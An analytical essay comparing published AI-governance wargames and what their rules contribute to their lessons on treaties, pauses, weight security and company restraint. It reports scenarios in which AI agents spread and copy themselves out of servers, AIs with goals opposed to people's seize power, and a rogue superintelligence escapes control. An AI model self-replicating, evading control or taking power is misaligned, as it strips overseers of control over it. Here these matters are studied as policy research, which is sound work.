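The campaigners' usual methods did badly. Advocates ran massive campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions, but consumers cared more about cheap and reliable food. An undercover investigation in China failed. AI company employees had more lasting influence through their money than through their labour. Vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and this worked until AGI arrived. The company could then replace them, and the US government ordered it to fire them. Elsewhere, employees of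 AI companies who cared about animals had become very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pressure on the movement grew as the United States and China moved towards war. A brief agreement to pause AI collapsed, and China stockpiled food. After meat producers lobbied the US government, it removed some organisations' tax-exempt status, and major funders stopped supporting animal rights groups. An early coalition between welfare and rights groups then became essential. One donor tried to assassinate the American president. Wherever war, unemployment or high prices threatened, governments put food security ahead of animal welfare.

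The same concern helped alternative proteins. Several governments treated them as strategic infrastructure, and AI sped up product development and manufacturing, but the American ban held back the industry in the United States. Sentient Futures concluded that campaigners should connect their aims to food security, build relationships with AI companies and prepare for sudden donations. Campaigns that need years to win over the public may not have enough time.

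The animal game's slide towards war is weak evidence about what would happen in the real world. An earlier version had ended the same way, but both versions came from an exercise about a race between the US and China, and the organisers decided when AGI arrived. They said afterwards that they would make players direct more of their actions at animals and fewer at the race. One player thought the animal organisations were "woefully underprepared" because they had come without a proper strategy, so their campaigns may have failed partly because of poor planning.

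One of the few gains for animals came from a government that was not leading the AI race. When the European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken under its regulations, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. The EU did not need a leading AI company or an army to win this concession, because China wanted to reach its customers. The advocates in Africa, who were trying to persuade shoppers to turn down cheap food, could not close a market in this way.

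## Which governance goals held up across the exercises, and which failed?

Ten governance goals come up often enough to compare across seven of the exercises. In the table, "asked for" means players said they wanted something, "adopted" means a team did it, and "effective" means it worked in play or coincided with a better ending. "Not tested" also covers goals that an exercise's published summary does not mention, though players may have discussed them. Assessing a model means finding out what it can do, while an audit checks whether a company is keeping its promises.

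| Goal | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercises | Two Moonshots | Robot Insurgency | Viral Uplift | European exercise | Canadian workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government ability to assess AI models | Not tested | Not tested | Asked for | Asked for | Not tested | Asked for | Asked for |
| Working channels with AI companies | Not tested | Not tested | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for |
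| Crisis plans and resilient infrastructure | Not tested | Not tested | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for |
| Protection of model weights | Effective in some games, failed in others | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Voluntary restraint by companies | Failed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
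| Audits of companies | Seldom adopted | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nationalisation or partnership | Effective in some games, failed in others | Not tested | Asked for | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Asked for |
| Restricting a rival's chips | Adopted, with partial effect | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Asked for |
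| Verified international agreement | Adopted in a few games, usually failed | Adopted in one variant, failed in the other | Asked for | Not tested | Not tested | Asked for | Asked for |
| Pause in AI development | Effective early, failed at the end | Effective in one variant, failed in the other | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Asked for |

Forty of the 70 cells are marked "not tested", and another 21 record only a request. The remaining nine all come from Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercises, where players act against each other. No published game with opponents has tested the three goals that officials request most. The published accounts of RAND's simulated crises hardly mention stolen models or companies that break their promises, the two problems that spoil many games of Intelligence Rising.

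### The three most common requests

Players asked for channels to AI companies and for crisis preparation in all five discussion exercises, though the evidence on company channels in Viral Uplift is a second-hand summary. In four of the exercises, they also asked for a way to assess AI models. The Viral Uplift players instead asked for ways to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons, according to Shenk and colleagues. An agency can do part of that by watching laboratories and equipment orders, without examining a model.

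Even in the four exercises that agree on assessment, it involved different tasks. In Two Moonshots, officials had to test an American company's claim and judge a Chinese timetable. The company wanted their help and would probably have given them access to its model, but they would have needed spies to assess the Chinese programme. Smith and colleagues report that players in Robot Insurgency wanted to capture and study versions of the hostile AI, which requires people who can quickly break into the systems it occupies. The European ministers had to measure how much a model already on the market was helping criminals. A government with an excellent laboratory for measuring this could still be unable to do the other tasks.

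Some of this capacity exists in Britain's AI Security Institute and in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US Department of Commerce. CAISI is also meant to be the companies' point of contact for testing.

The channels between companies and governments that several exercises asked for may not give governments full or accurate information. A company that wants support, as in Two Moonshots, will talk freely, but one whose own model is causing the damage, as in the European exercise, has good reason to keep quiet. Intelligence Rising lets any company talk to any government in every turn, and American companies used these talks both to lobby for safety funding and to mislead. Governments therefore need someone who can check what companies tell them, which is a stronger argument for independent assessment than the number of exercises that asked for it.

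Crisis preparation ranges from disease surveillance to backup payment systems, so almost any crisis would support some form of it. The Canadian workshop did the most to sort the measures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" actions, which would help in most futures, from "necessary bets", which a government needs only if a particular future arrives. The no-regrets actions include monitoring AI incidents, agreeing on emergency protocols with other countries, hardening computer systems, and keeping physical copies of essential knowledge in case somebody has to shut down the internet. The necessary bets include "kill switches" for a superintelligence, stockpiles, and citizen defence brigades.

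The usual approach would be to carry out the no-regrets actions and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it may be necessary to start on both at the same time, because AI could advance suddenly and the costs are modest compared with the stakes. That argument is easier to accept for a written emergency plan than for citizen defence brigades, and the workshop participants didn't have to fund any of the actions.

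### Company restraint and audits

In Intelligence Rising, companies secretly broke their promises, and no team that had radically transformative AI ready held it back when the facilitator offered the chance. This is one of the clearest failures in these exercises, but it comes from a single game, in which a team can win by getting far enough ahead.

Companies could also have stopped in the AI 2027 exercises, but most runs still ended in superintelligence. The published accounts don't show whether companies refused to stop or were never asked. RAND's cabinet crises have no company player who could show restraint. The Canadian workshop's background paper assumes the result. In its story about a rogue superintelligence, reckless companies beat cautious competitors that build safe or carefully contained systems.

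Players did not hold back when a competitor was close, so a rule that binds all the leading companies at once might work where separate promises failed. The games don't show whether it would, because government teams usually regulated too late.

Audits are the obvious way to enforce such a rule, but players rarely used an action on them. The Canadian participants suggested less demanding measures: transparency requirements, incident reporting modelled on aviation, and protection for whistleblowers. Intelligence Rising has no obvious place for a whistleblower, because two or three players make up an entire company. If the Microsoft team secretly breaks a treaty, there is nobody else inside Microsoft to tell a journalist.

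A designer could add a player who works at the laboratory, or roll a die for a leak every turn. If the chance of a leak were, say, 10 per cent per turn, a secret project lasting three turns would stay secret 73 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent, it would stay secret about a third of the time, and companies might be more reluctant to cheat.

### State control and restrictions on chips

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising considered nationalisation the best way to win, but the score doesn't measure how the winner then uses its power.

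The Canadian participants worried more about this. Those who discussed rival companies with superintelligence expected governments to try to take control once they understood its strategic importance, and recommended agreeing in advance on how that might happen. They also listed nationalisation as a risk because it could raise tensions between states. Another group, which imagined a single superintelligence under American control, discussed power struggles inside the United States, up to a military coup.

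Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that even citizens of established democracies may be safer if an international body controls the most powerful AI. They reason that courts and parliaments might not stop a faction that has both the army and a superintelligence. If rival military powers share control, each can threaten to retaliate when another tries to seize the system.

The European players' trouble with FlowGPT's developer suggests that a state may find it harder to admit a product is dangerous when it owns or backs the developer, though that stake may also make it easier for the state to slow a race.

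State control does not imply caution either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers an almost complete US government takeover of AI development, notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

Restricting a rival's chips slowed that rival in play but did not stop it. The clearest case is the military seizure of TSMC's factories in Intelligence Rising. Some players in Two Moonshots wanted to counter China's progress, though Predd and colleagues do not mention chips as the means in their list of takeaways. The Canadian participants who discussed a contest between two state-controlled superintelligences considered export controls necessary, but warned that governments would have to apply them carefully to avoid worsening the tension.

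Some of the work of enforcing chip controls would be just as useful for a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States close gaps in its controls and track sales of American chips. Plan A relies on the same kind of sales records to trace existing chips. A government that wants to keep both racing and bargaining as options therefore has a reason to start recording these sales now.

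### Agreements and pauses

Pauses were associated with better endings in two exercises. The evidence for agreements is weaker, because someone usually cheated on the few treaties made in Intelligence Rising, and the pause agreement in the animal campaigners' game soon collapsed.

In the AI 2027 variants, the agreement was itself the pause. A worried United States got a pause but a worried China did not, and this difference is the main source of the idea that everything depends on who leads.

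Those are single runs, and their outcomes depended on how dangerous the leading side thought AI was. American advisers in Two Moonshots disagreed about how dangerous it was, so the evidence shows only that an American-led pause would be easier to achieve than a Chinese-led one, not that it is likely.

Verification is the least tested part of this goal. Players in Two Moonshots and the European exercise wanted international arrangements, but among the discussion exercises, only the Canadian participants are recorded as asking for ways to verify one. They also described a case that would fool most inspectors, in which a country with the only superintelligence fears an attack, signs an agreement, pretends to destroy the system and secretly keeps using it. Inspectors can watch a data centre close, but they can hardly prove that nobody kept a copy of the files. They would have to find the chips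 running the copy.

The goal that best fits the games' results is to prepare the means to slow or pause AI before anyone decides to use them. Players of Intelligence Rising usually started talking too late to agree on sound terms. If they had already agreed on a mechanism and put it in place, they would only have to decide whether to use it. That decision could still be too difficult in the last turn, but no published game has tested this.

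### Protecting model weights, exercise by exercise

A company can spend years and billions of dollars on a model, but a thief who copies its weights has the model the same day. The value of protecting weights varied more across the exercises than the value of any other goal.

Intelligence Rising gives this goal the most support. Thefts were common in its games, and the facilitators thought they were likely to trigger war. Teams that guarded a laboratory together did better, though not always.

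The AI 2027 exercises normally begin after China has stolen a model's weights, but that theft need not decide the outcome. The stolen weights don't include the victim's next model, so security still matters after the first failure. If the American-led pause began from this standard opening, it held even though China already had a copy of the weights.

Players in Two Moonshots asked whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. That depends partly on whether the country can prevent theft of the model's weights, since a rival that stole them in the first month would be at most a month behind. The published takeaways do not mention theft, but they do mention giving companies access to classified data. This would make theft more harmful, because a thief might be able to extract some of that data from a model trained on it.

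In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents have spread by themselves, and the government wants copies to study. Some measures against theft, such as limits on how much data can leave a secure server, would also make it harder for an AI to copy itself out. A company that keeps good records of its models could also help investigators quickly. The players didn't mention either benefit in their requests.

The model restrictions that players debated in Viral Uplift only work while a company controls the weights and can refuse customers. Once an equally capable open-weight model appears, as in the European exercise, criminals have no reason to steal the protected one. The restrictions therefore protect against misuse for about as long as the protected model is more capable than the open ones.

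The Canadian workshop is the only exercise whose documents connect security with the number of frontier developers. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenario with two or more controllable superintelligences, competitors catch up partly by hacking each other's weights and designs, including methods for controlling the systems. No competitor is sure enough of a lead to attack. The theft spreads dangerous technology, but it also spreads safety methods and leaves the rivals roughly equal.

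When participants discussed a single superintelligence under American control, they named nuclear confrontation as the main risk. An adversary might strike before the gap became too large, and perfect security for model weights would help create that gap. Protecting weights is on neither the no-regrets list nor the list of necessary bets, perhaps because it could raise risk as well as reduce it, though hardening computer systems in general is listed.

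An example with invented numbers shows both effects. A leading company is 12 months ahead and wants to spend six months on safety work. If its weights are secure, it can do that work and still be first. If a rival can steal the weights and cut the gap to two months, the company would lose its lead by spending six months on safety, so it hurries.

During the same 12 months, the rival cannot use theft to get back into the race. If it expects the winner to dominate it permanently, it may consider attacking while it still can. Security therefore removes one cause of conflict but strengthens the rival's motive to attack. It is also doubtful that security leads to much caution, since no team in Intelligence Rising chose to wait once its system was ready.

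This suggests combining security with some assurance for the side that is behind, such as the guarantee of autonomy that Intelligence Rising's facilitators came to favour. Security also becomes more valuable during a pause, because if both sides stop at the same level, a theft by a third party outside the agreement could restart the race.

Guarding weights alone would not preserve a lead, because rivals could still obtain a company's algorithmic insights, meaning ways to get more out of the same computing power. According to RAND, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years' worth of insights could match a model with an eighth of the computing power. A company can put its weights on a few secured servers, but its insights are in code, documents, messages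 and people's heads. Intelligence Rising counts thefts of weights and of research secrets together, so its results don't show which loss did more harm.

A competitor can also get around the security on a better model's weights by training its own model on that model's answers, a practice called distillation. IFP wants the US government to help companies counter it.

Companies probably can't provide the necessary security alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites RAND's finding that it may be impossible to protect model weights from a determined state without government help. IFP recommends that the defence department, the intelligence agencies and CAISI establish consensus guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that no such standard was in place at the time.

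### Which futures did the exercises cover?

A goal may do well in every exercise and still be a bad choice if AI develops in a way that none of them represents. A trajectory has a timing, a speed, a leader and a degree of difficulty in making AI safe:

| Exercise | Time covered | Speed | Who is ahead | Difficulty of making AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 8 to 12 years | Gradual, with the top level near the end | Changes with play | Depends on safety research and a die roll |
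| AI 2027 exercises | Months, from April 2027 | Superintelligence within a year | An American company, with China close behind | Depends on a draw of the AI's goals |
| Two Moonshots | A near-future crisis | AGI now or within a year, if the claims are true | An American company, possibly China | Left open |
| Robot Insurgency | About a week, in late 2025 or early 2026 | Rogue agents already worldwide | Nobody is in control | Control has already failed |
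| Viral Uplift | A near-future crisis | AI can already design a dangerous virus | Several states and other groups | The danger is misuse |
| European exercise | A near-future crisis | An open model catches up between turns | A government-backed company, then its open rival as well | The danger is misuse |
| Canadian workshop | The world in 2030 | Five paths, from a stall to superintelligence | Many developers, a few or one | Mostly under control in four futures, out of control in one |

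Except for Intelligence Rising, none of these exercises is set more than about five years ahead. The date of the Robot Insurgency crisis has already passed, which doesn't undermine the exercise, because its purpose was to find out what officials would need. RAND has also used other scenarios, and Girven mentions economic disruption as one of the subjects, so some of the unpublished runs may involve less sudden crises.

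Only one group at the Canadian workshop examined a stall in AI progress in detail. Its participants concluded that security would still change a great deal, because companies, armies and criminals would keep adopting existing systems. They worried about companies that had grown too powerful for national laws, and about many essential services depending on the same few AI systems. They also thought security agencies might notice too late that attackers had gained an advantage.

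Even in the only slow future in the set, that group wanted shared methods of evaluating AI, closer exchange between security services and companies, and systems that can resist AI-enabled attacks. The three most common requests therefore held up, at least as requests. Other goals matter much less in that future. In the written version of the stall, companies in most countries catch up with the frontier and prices fall, so a stolen model is worth little and a pause would have almost nothing to stop.

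*Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, includes paths on which AI capabilities level off. These are written scenarios, not games, but a designer could use one to open an exercise about slower AI progress.

The AI leader in these exercises is nearly always American or Chinese. The Canadian organisers sketched futures in which another country or an international organisation controls the only superintelligence, but the workshop's recorded discussions of a single superintelligence are about American and Chinese control. Some participants called sole Chinese control the worst thing that could happen, and the group identified no benefits to it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to think that a Chinese victory would be far better than a global catastrophe. People who disagree about how bad Chinese control would be will also disagree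 about how much risk of catastrophe to accept to stay ahead of China, and so about whether a given treaty is worth signing.

The goals are hard to rank because no published exercise varies the difficulty of making AI safe while keeping everything else the same. If safety turns out to be easy, a long pause delays the benefits of AI for little gain, and preventing misuse matters more. If safety is very hard, a short pause achieves little, and restraint by a single company achieves even less.

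Governments could also bring about a slow future through policy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a plateau in which countries adopt existing AI and jointly prevent anything close to AGI. They think it would be hard to maintain, but potentially very prosperous and much less precarious than a plateau that might end with the next breakthrough.

This is also what a successful pause would look like after a few years, and no published run describes one in detail. Better algorithms would make the pause increasingly hard to maintain. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a project that required a giant data centre when the pause began would need only about 1/180 as many chips five years later. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because there would be fewer large experiments to learn from. The parties would still have to keep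 lowering the limit on unlicensed computing power, each time persuading a new group of companies and perhaps a new president. A game could begin the day after the treaty is signed and ask the players to keep it for five years.

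## How far did the rules and the players produce the lessons?

When teams in Intelligence Rising sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator may ask each team in private whether it will comply or try to cheat. At least one team usually cheats. But a team that hears this question learns that cheating is possible, that nobody else is listening, and that the facilitator expects some teams to cheat. Some teams would have cheated without the prompt, but how many can't be determined from the published games, which include no comparison of treaties with and without the question.

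Many of the lessons from these exercises have a design choice like this behind them:

| Design choice | Lesson it favours | What players still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Secret moves (Intelligence Rising) | Companies deceive governments | Whom to deceive, and about what |
| A technology tree that leads to radically transformative AI (Intelligence Rising) | Somebody builds it within about a decade | Whether to pause on the way |
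| Neglected harms lower the stability score (Intelligence Rising) | Slow governments cause instability | Whether to deal with the harms early |
| A private question about cheating (Intelligence Rising) | Treaties fail | Whether to cheat |
| A plot that worsens whatever players advise (RAND) | Governments must prepare in advance | Which preparations to ask for |
| Goals for the AI that the organisers set (AI 2027) | AI may seize power | How to detect it and respond |

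A lesson can be true even if a game's rules make players more likely to reach it. Real governments consider in private whether to keep a treaty, and real companies have secrets. But if a rule builds in the result, seeing that result in play adds little evidence beyond whatever reasons the designers had for the rule.

### Competition by design

Avin and colleagues chose some of these rules in Intelligence Rising to study competition and secrecy, including what leads a team to hide its research and how others respond when they suspect it. They also limited each team's AI talent because they thought the tension created by scarcity would push players towards more creative solutions. The game needed secrets and scarcity for these purposes, but the frequent races and deceptions are therefore partly what the designers set out to produce.

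The stability score is the clearest case. The rules subtract points when harms go unaddressed, so slow governments were bound to lower it. The players' only contribution was to act slowly.

Comparing teams in the same game is more informative because they play under the same rules. American companies deceived their own government much more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. The secret-move rule applied to both, so it can't explain the difference. The difference must come from how the players saw the two countries or how the facilitators treated them.

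According to CSER, fixing the rules made players' experiences more consistent and allowed less expert facilitators to run the game. Fixed rules also make it harder to interpret a pattern that recurs in many games. It may recur because people tend to behave that way, or because every group played by the same rules.

### Why several winners are dangerous

Everyone loses in Intelligence Rising if any developer fails its safety roll. If each developer has an 80 per cent chance of passing, a game with one developer ends safely 80 per cent of the time. A game with two ends safely 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and a game with three 51 per cent.

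Having several winners is more dangerous in these games partly because each additional winner adds another chance of failure, even if no developer cuts corners. A facilitator who watched many such games would be right to report the greater danger, but that pattern alone wouldn't show that competition makes developers careless.

Competition could also make each developer less safe. If it lowered each of the three developers' chances of passing from 80 to 70 per cent, the chance of all three passing would fall from 51 to 34 per cent. The players' behaviour would explain that fall, while the difference between 80 and 51 would come from multiplying the chances. To separate the two effects, facilitators could record each team's chance before it rolls and compare games with one developer to games with several.

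Separate rolls also assume that developers fail independently. If safety depends mostly on whether one widely used training method works, all three developers will probably succeed or fail together, and three are not much more dangerous than one. A single roll for everyone would model that case better. Playing more of these games cannot settle which assumption is closer to the truth, because that is a technical question about AI.

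### No refusals in 43 games

No team in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 43 games held back radically transformative AI once it was ready to deploy. Some of the games never reached that choice, and the games were not independent, so the true refusal rate could be higher than the upper limit of about 7 per cent that a simple calculation gives with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation assumes 43 independent games that all reached the choice. If teams refused in 7 per cent of such games on average, 43 games without a refusal would happen only about 4 per cent of the time (0.93 to the power of 43).

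A game can end before anyone has such a system, because stability collapses or time runs out, and it then provides no evidence about refusal. If only 20 of the 43 games reached the choice, the upper limit would be 14 per cent.

The games were also connected, because three facilitators ran them all and many of the players came from the same professional circles. A facilitator who expects every team to deploy may ask the question in a way that makes refusing seem odd. If the 43 games contained only as much information as ten independent ones, the limit would be 26 per cent. In the extreme case, where each facilitator's games count as a single observation, it would be 63 per cent.

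Even a reliable figure would describe behaviour under rules that reward deployment. Suppose two teams are ready on the final turn, each with an 80 per cent chance of passing. If one holds back, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 64 to 80 per cent, but that team gives up its chance to win by deploying and has no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. A player who wants to win should therefore deploy, though one who cares most about the fictional world's survival might wait.

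The incentive to deploy is somewhat realistic, since a real company would also be under pressure to do so. But a company's managers would have to live with the result, while the players knew the game was about to end. The lack of refusals is good evidence that concern about AI safety didn't make people give up a win in this game, but much weaker evidence about what a company would do.

### Worsening plots and prepared answers

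Players in RAND's exercises aren't scored, but they also can't improve the course of the scenario. In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents have spread around the world by the second turn, however good the players' advice was in the first. Players can ask for options that aren't on the prepared list, but the list still affects where the discussion starts.

The scenario also contributed heavily to the request for better attribution, the leading result of that exercise. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity, and their outline of the first turn lists how to respond to this uncertainty as one of the main decisions, so any group was likely to discuss attribution. The players' reasoning is more informative. They concluded that the best responses to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI were incompatible, which explains why attribution would matter.

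Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because the harm could be very large, even though it is unclear how it would happen. They also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible when the aim is to make good use of busy participants' time, but it means later groups did a slightly different exercise from earlier ones.

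The note-taking also shaped the results. RAND's notetakers were looking for missing capabilities and plans, so a player who thought the government already had adequate tools would have added little to the record. Players also knew that an AI was responsible by the time they reconsidered their first advice, and almost anyone with that hindsight would want to have known sooner.

The organisers have a different kind of influence in the AI 2027 exercises, where they choose which goals the AI might have and how likely each one is. Suppose the AI is given goals that conflict with what people want in six runs out of ten. If it takes over in six runs out of ten, the endings match the organisers' starting estimate and it is hard to see what the players contributed. If it takes over in only three, the players probably helped prevent some takeovers. The AI Futures Project has not published the figures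 needed for this comparison.

The project's picture of the future also enters through its facilitator's rulings on plans that players improvise.

### One pause game on each side

The two AI 2027 games about a pause come closest to a controlled comparison. The humans won in the game where the American government was worried, and the AIs won in the game where the Chinese government was worried.

Luck could easily explain this. If it made no difference which country led, and each game was as likely to go well as badly, this exact result would occur one time in four. An equally clean split over six games, three led by each country, would occur by luck one time in 64.

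The two games also differed in more than which country was worried about AI, because the AI's goals came from a random draw and the Chinese leaders would not accept American dominance. A cleaner comparison would use the same AI goals in both games and worried governments that feared AI equally and set equally demanding terms.

The standard exercise is a rough third case, in which neither government is told to be unusually worried, and it usually ends in superintelligence. There seems to be no published run in which both governments are worried. Such a run would be worth playing, because if two worried and competent governments still failed to agree, the main obstacle would be mistrust or difficulty with verification rather than disbelief in the danger.

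### Who was at the table

Between a fifth and a half of all the players probably took part in the five Intelligence Rising games at effective altruism conferences, which were much larger than the other 38 games.

This selection makes the lack of refusals more striking, because people who already worry about AI should be the most willing to refuse deployment. But they have also read a lot about secret projects and reckless races, and may act these out because they expect the story to go that way. Their games are therefore weaker evidence that other people would deceive and race too.

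Playing a role also changes how people interpret information. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people who saw the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role. In another experiment, by Babcock and colleagues, players interpreted the same briefing differently depending on their role. A player running an AI company may therefore find an ambiguous safety test more reassuring than the player acting as president does. This difference is probably realistic, since real executives have the same reasons for optimism.

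It is less clear that a Western player's version of China is realistic. The role may lead the player to favour Chinese interests, but the player's idea of those interests comes largely from Western sources. The close cooperation between the Chinese government and its company in Intelligence Rising might be accurate, or it might be what people in London and Washington expect. Even the company roles had this problem. In the early structured games, many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but not of what a technology chief executive or the head of an AI laboratory does. Yet some of the strongest claims from the later games are about how companies behave.

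Designers also remove roles because they are dull to play. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer, describes a test of The Endgame, an AI game for about 40 people. The game's creator, D. Scott Phoenix, had dropped the European Union because its players had found little to do. That left the United States and China, which went to war early in the game. The essay suggests that including only two states may presuppose a conflict between them. Intelligence Rising's designers left out weaker teams for a similar reason. Both decisions probably improved the sessions, but they removed countries that might have mediated, supplied inspectors or refused to take sides.

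In RAND's exercise, analysts often stood in for officials. RAND invited people whose current or most recent office dealt with AI or national security, people recommended by those invitees or by RAND's own AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Officials who think AGI is a fantasy were therefore less likely to attend. The three runs dominated by analysts produced many of the same requests as the run with only officials. Analysts may be good substitutes, or the scenario may have led everyone to the same requests.

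The people who design these exercises usually also run them and write them up, so their own views can shape the lessons. Avin and colleagues tried to limit this in their early games by holding a debrief, in which they revealed the hidden moves and asked players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. They considered this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases. Publishing those disagreements would also help readers, since a player who thinks a treaty failed because of an unreasonable ruling would draw a different lesson from the game.

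### What nuclear wargames show about rules

Researchers who study nuclear crises have compared far more games, under much stricter conditions. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analyses 425 games of SIGNAL, an online game in which three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for resources and territory. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) covers 115 teams, with 580 players in total, that acted as national cabinets in the International Crisis War Game.

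The two games differed greatly in how often players used nuclear weapons. SIGNAL's published estimates imply that somebody used one in about 73 per cent of games. In the International Crisis War Game, no team used one in the milder crisis, and 9 per cent did in the more serious one, in which a nuclear-armed neighbour had invaded.

The players and situations differed too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, but the gap is very large. SIGNAL's players compete for the highest score on an abstract map. The cabinets had no score, and many of their members wrote that they wanted to avoid nuclear war. Like SIGNAL, Intelligence Rising has scores and a winner, while RAND's exercises are more like the cabinet game. If players seem more ruthless in Intelligence Rising than in RAND's crises, the format could be much of the reason.

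SIGNAL also shows how much a known ending can affect play. Its players know which round is last and that nobody can retaliate after it. In the games with only high-yield nuclear weapons, the estimated share with nuclear use falls from 73 to 61 per cent when Reddie and Goldblum leave out the final round. So in roughly one game in eight, players used these weapons only in the final round. Players of Intelligence Rising also often make the decision to deploy on the final turn.

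Reddie and Goldblum tested whether adding weapons with a lower yield or special effects makes nuclear use more likely. It did in a survey that asked people what they would advise in situations like those in the game, but the game itself, in which people competed, showed no statistically significant effect. The odds of nuclear use in the game were 2 per cent higher with the new weapons, or 24 per cent higher when the final round was excluded.

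Even with 425 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 2 per cent estimate runs from odds about a third lower to odds more than 50 per cent higher. Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising, with different groups, facilitators and circumstances, are unlikely to isolate the effect of a single rule.

### What the experiments found about fear, expertise and AI

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to one of four situations. Some had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them, some were in both positions, and some were in neither. In the more serious crisis, 21 per cent of the teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of those that had the weapon and were also vulnerable. No team without the cyber weapon did, including those that knew they were vulnerable,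 although a common theory holds that the vulnerable side will strike first out of fear.

Many of the vulnerable teams became more cautious about using nuclear weapons, although some handed launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to automated systems, which creates other dangers. The researchers concluded that overconfidence was a greater danger than fear.

Only the comparison between groups suggested that confidence led to the nuclear attacks. If every team had been both armed and vulnerable, the researchers could easily have blamed fear for the attacks they saw. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising think the trailing bloc attacks because it fears permanent domination. They may be right, and players did give that reason. But the trailing bloc often led in cyber power, so confidence that an attack would work could also explain some of those wars. If so, a promise of autonomy after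 the race would prevent fewer wars than the facilitators hope.

In SIGNAL, players' education, knowledge of nuclear issues and national security jobs mostly made a negligible difference to whether a game included nuclear use, which is mildly reassuring. But each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that somebody would use a high-yield weapon by about 40 per cent, and women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first. Reddie and Goldblum tested many relationships of this kind, so one or two could be due to chance. Their players came from a university laboratory and other convenient sources, including an online labour market, so the results can't show that an analyst would act like a deputy secretary.

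*Algorithmic Stability*, a wargame study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, used players with at least ten years in national security. In early 2023, they played through a crisis between nuclear powers. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far the rival had built AI into its national security system. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

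The AI in that study was far less dramatic than AGI, but the result suggests a useful check on RAND's findings. Officials may ask for attribution, backup systems and a way to contact Beijing in any large cyber crisis. RAND could test this by having some groups play Robot Insurgency with human hackers in place of the AI agents. Requests that came up only in the AI version would be specific to AI, while those that came up in both would still be worthwhile as lessons about cyberattacks in general.

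### What the designers can say in reply

The designers mostly didn't set out to test policies. Avin and colleagues say their role-plays are meant to train people who work on AI and policy, and to explore possible futures. They value strange endings, and cite DeWeerd's finding that people reject forecasts that differ from their own, even though they would accept the same events once they had happened. Smith and colleagues use games because nobody yet understands which factors matter most in an AGI crisis, and they hope to improve the country's preparations. The AI 2027 session that Adler attended was meant to help players understand and handle rapid AI development.

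For these purposes, it makes sense for a plot to get worse. People preparing for an emergency learn more from a simulated crisis than from an uneventful scenario, and a player who has been deceived in a game may ask better questions of a real company. These benefits don't depend on deception being as frequent in the game as it is in reality.

The defence does not cover every conclusion the designers have published. A game can teach players that nationalisation is possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues go further and think it gave the best chance of winning, but that chance depends on how the rules and the facilitators decide who wins.

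The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made its technology advance quickly, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to their own forecasts. This weakens the objection that the game puts governments under pressure only because it fits too much change into a few years. By contrast, the AI 2027 project estimates that real progress has been somewhat slower than in the story behind its exercises.

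But the designers built the pace into the game. Getting it right supports their starting assumptions but is little evidence that real governments will behave like the players. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to deploy radically transformative AI, so events have not tested the more important claims.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the game missed the role of start-ups. Its company teams all represent established giants, and none represents a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An established company can pay for AI research from its other businesses and could survive a delay, while a start-up that depends on investors might lose its funding if it waited. But the start-up's founders may have started it because they thought the large companies were careless. Adding start-ups could therefore make the race in the game either faster or more cautious, and the existing runs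 can't show which.

### Separating the rule from the lesson

An experiment could measure how much of the cheating on treaties comes from the rules. Every group would start from the same signed treaty, which would also avoid the problem that few groups reach one. The organisers would then change two things at random.

In half of the groups, the facilitator would ask each team in private whether it wanted to cheat. In the other half, teams could still cheat, but they would have to think of it themselves and write it on the same order form that everyone fills in each turn. Separately, half of the groups would know which turn was the last. For the rest, the facilitator would roll a die after each turn to decide whether the game continued. This gives four versions:

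| | Players know the last turn | Players don't know the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator asks about cheating | Version A | Version B |
| Facilitator does not ask | Version C | Version D |

The main result would be what the teams wrote on their forms before anyone rolled a die, so it wouldn't depend on a ruling about whether the cheating worked. The organisers would publish their definition of cheating in advance. Facilitators who had not designed the game would each lead all four versions. Someone who did not know which version a group had played would classify the forms. Players would also write down their reasons individually before the debrief, where they might settle on a shared explanation.

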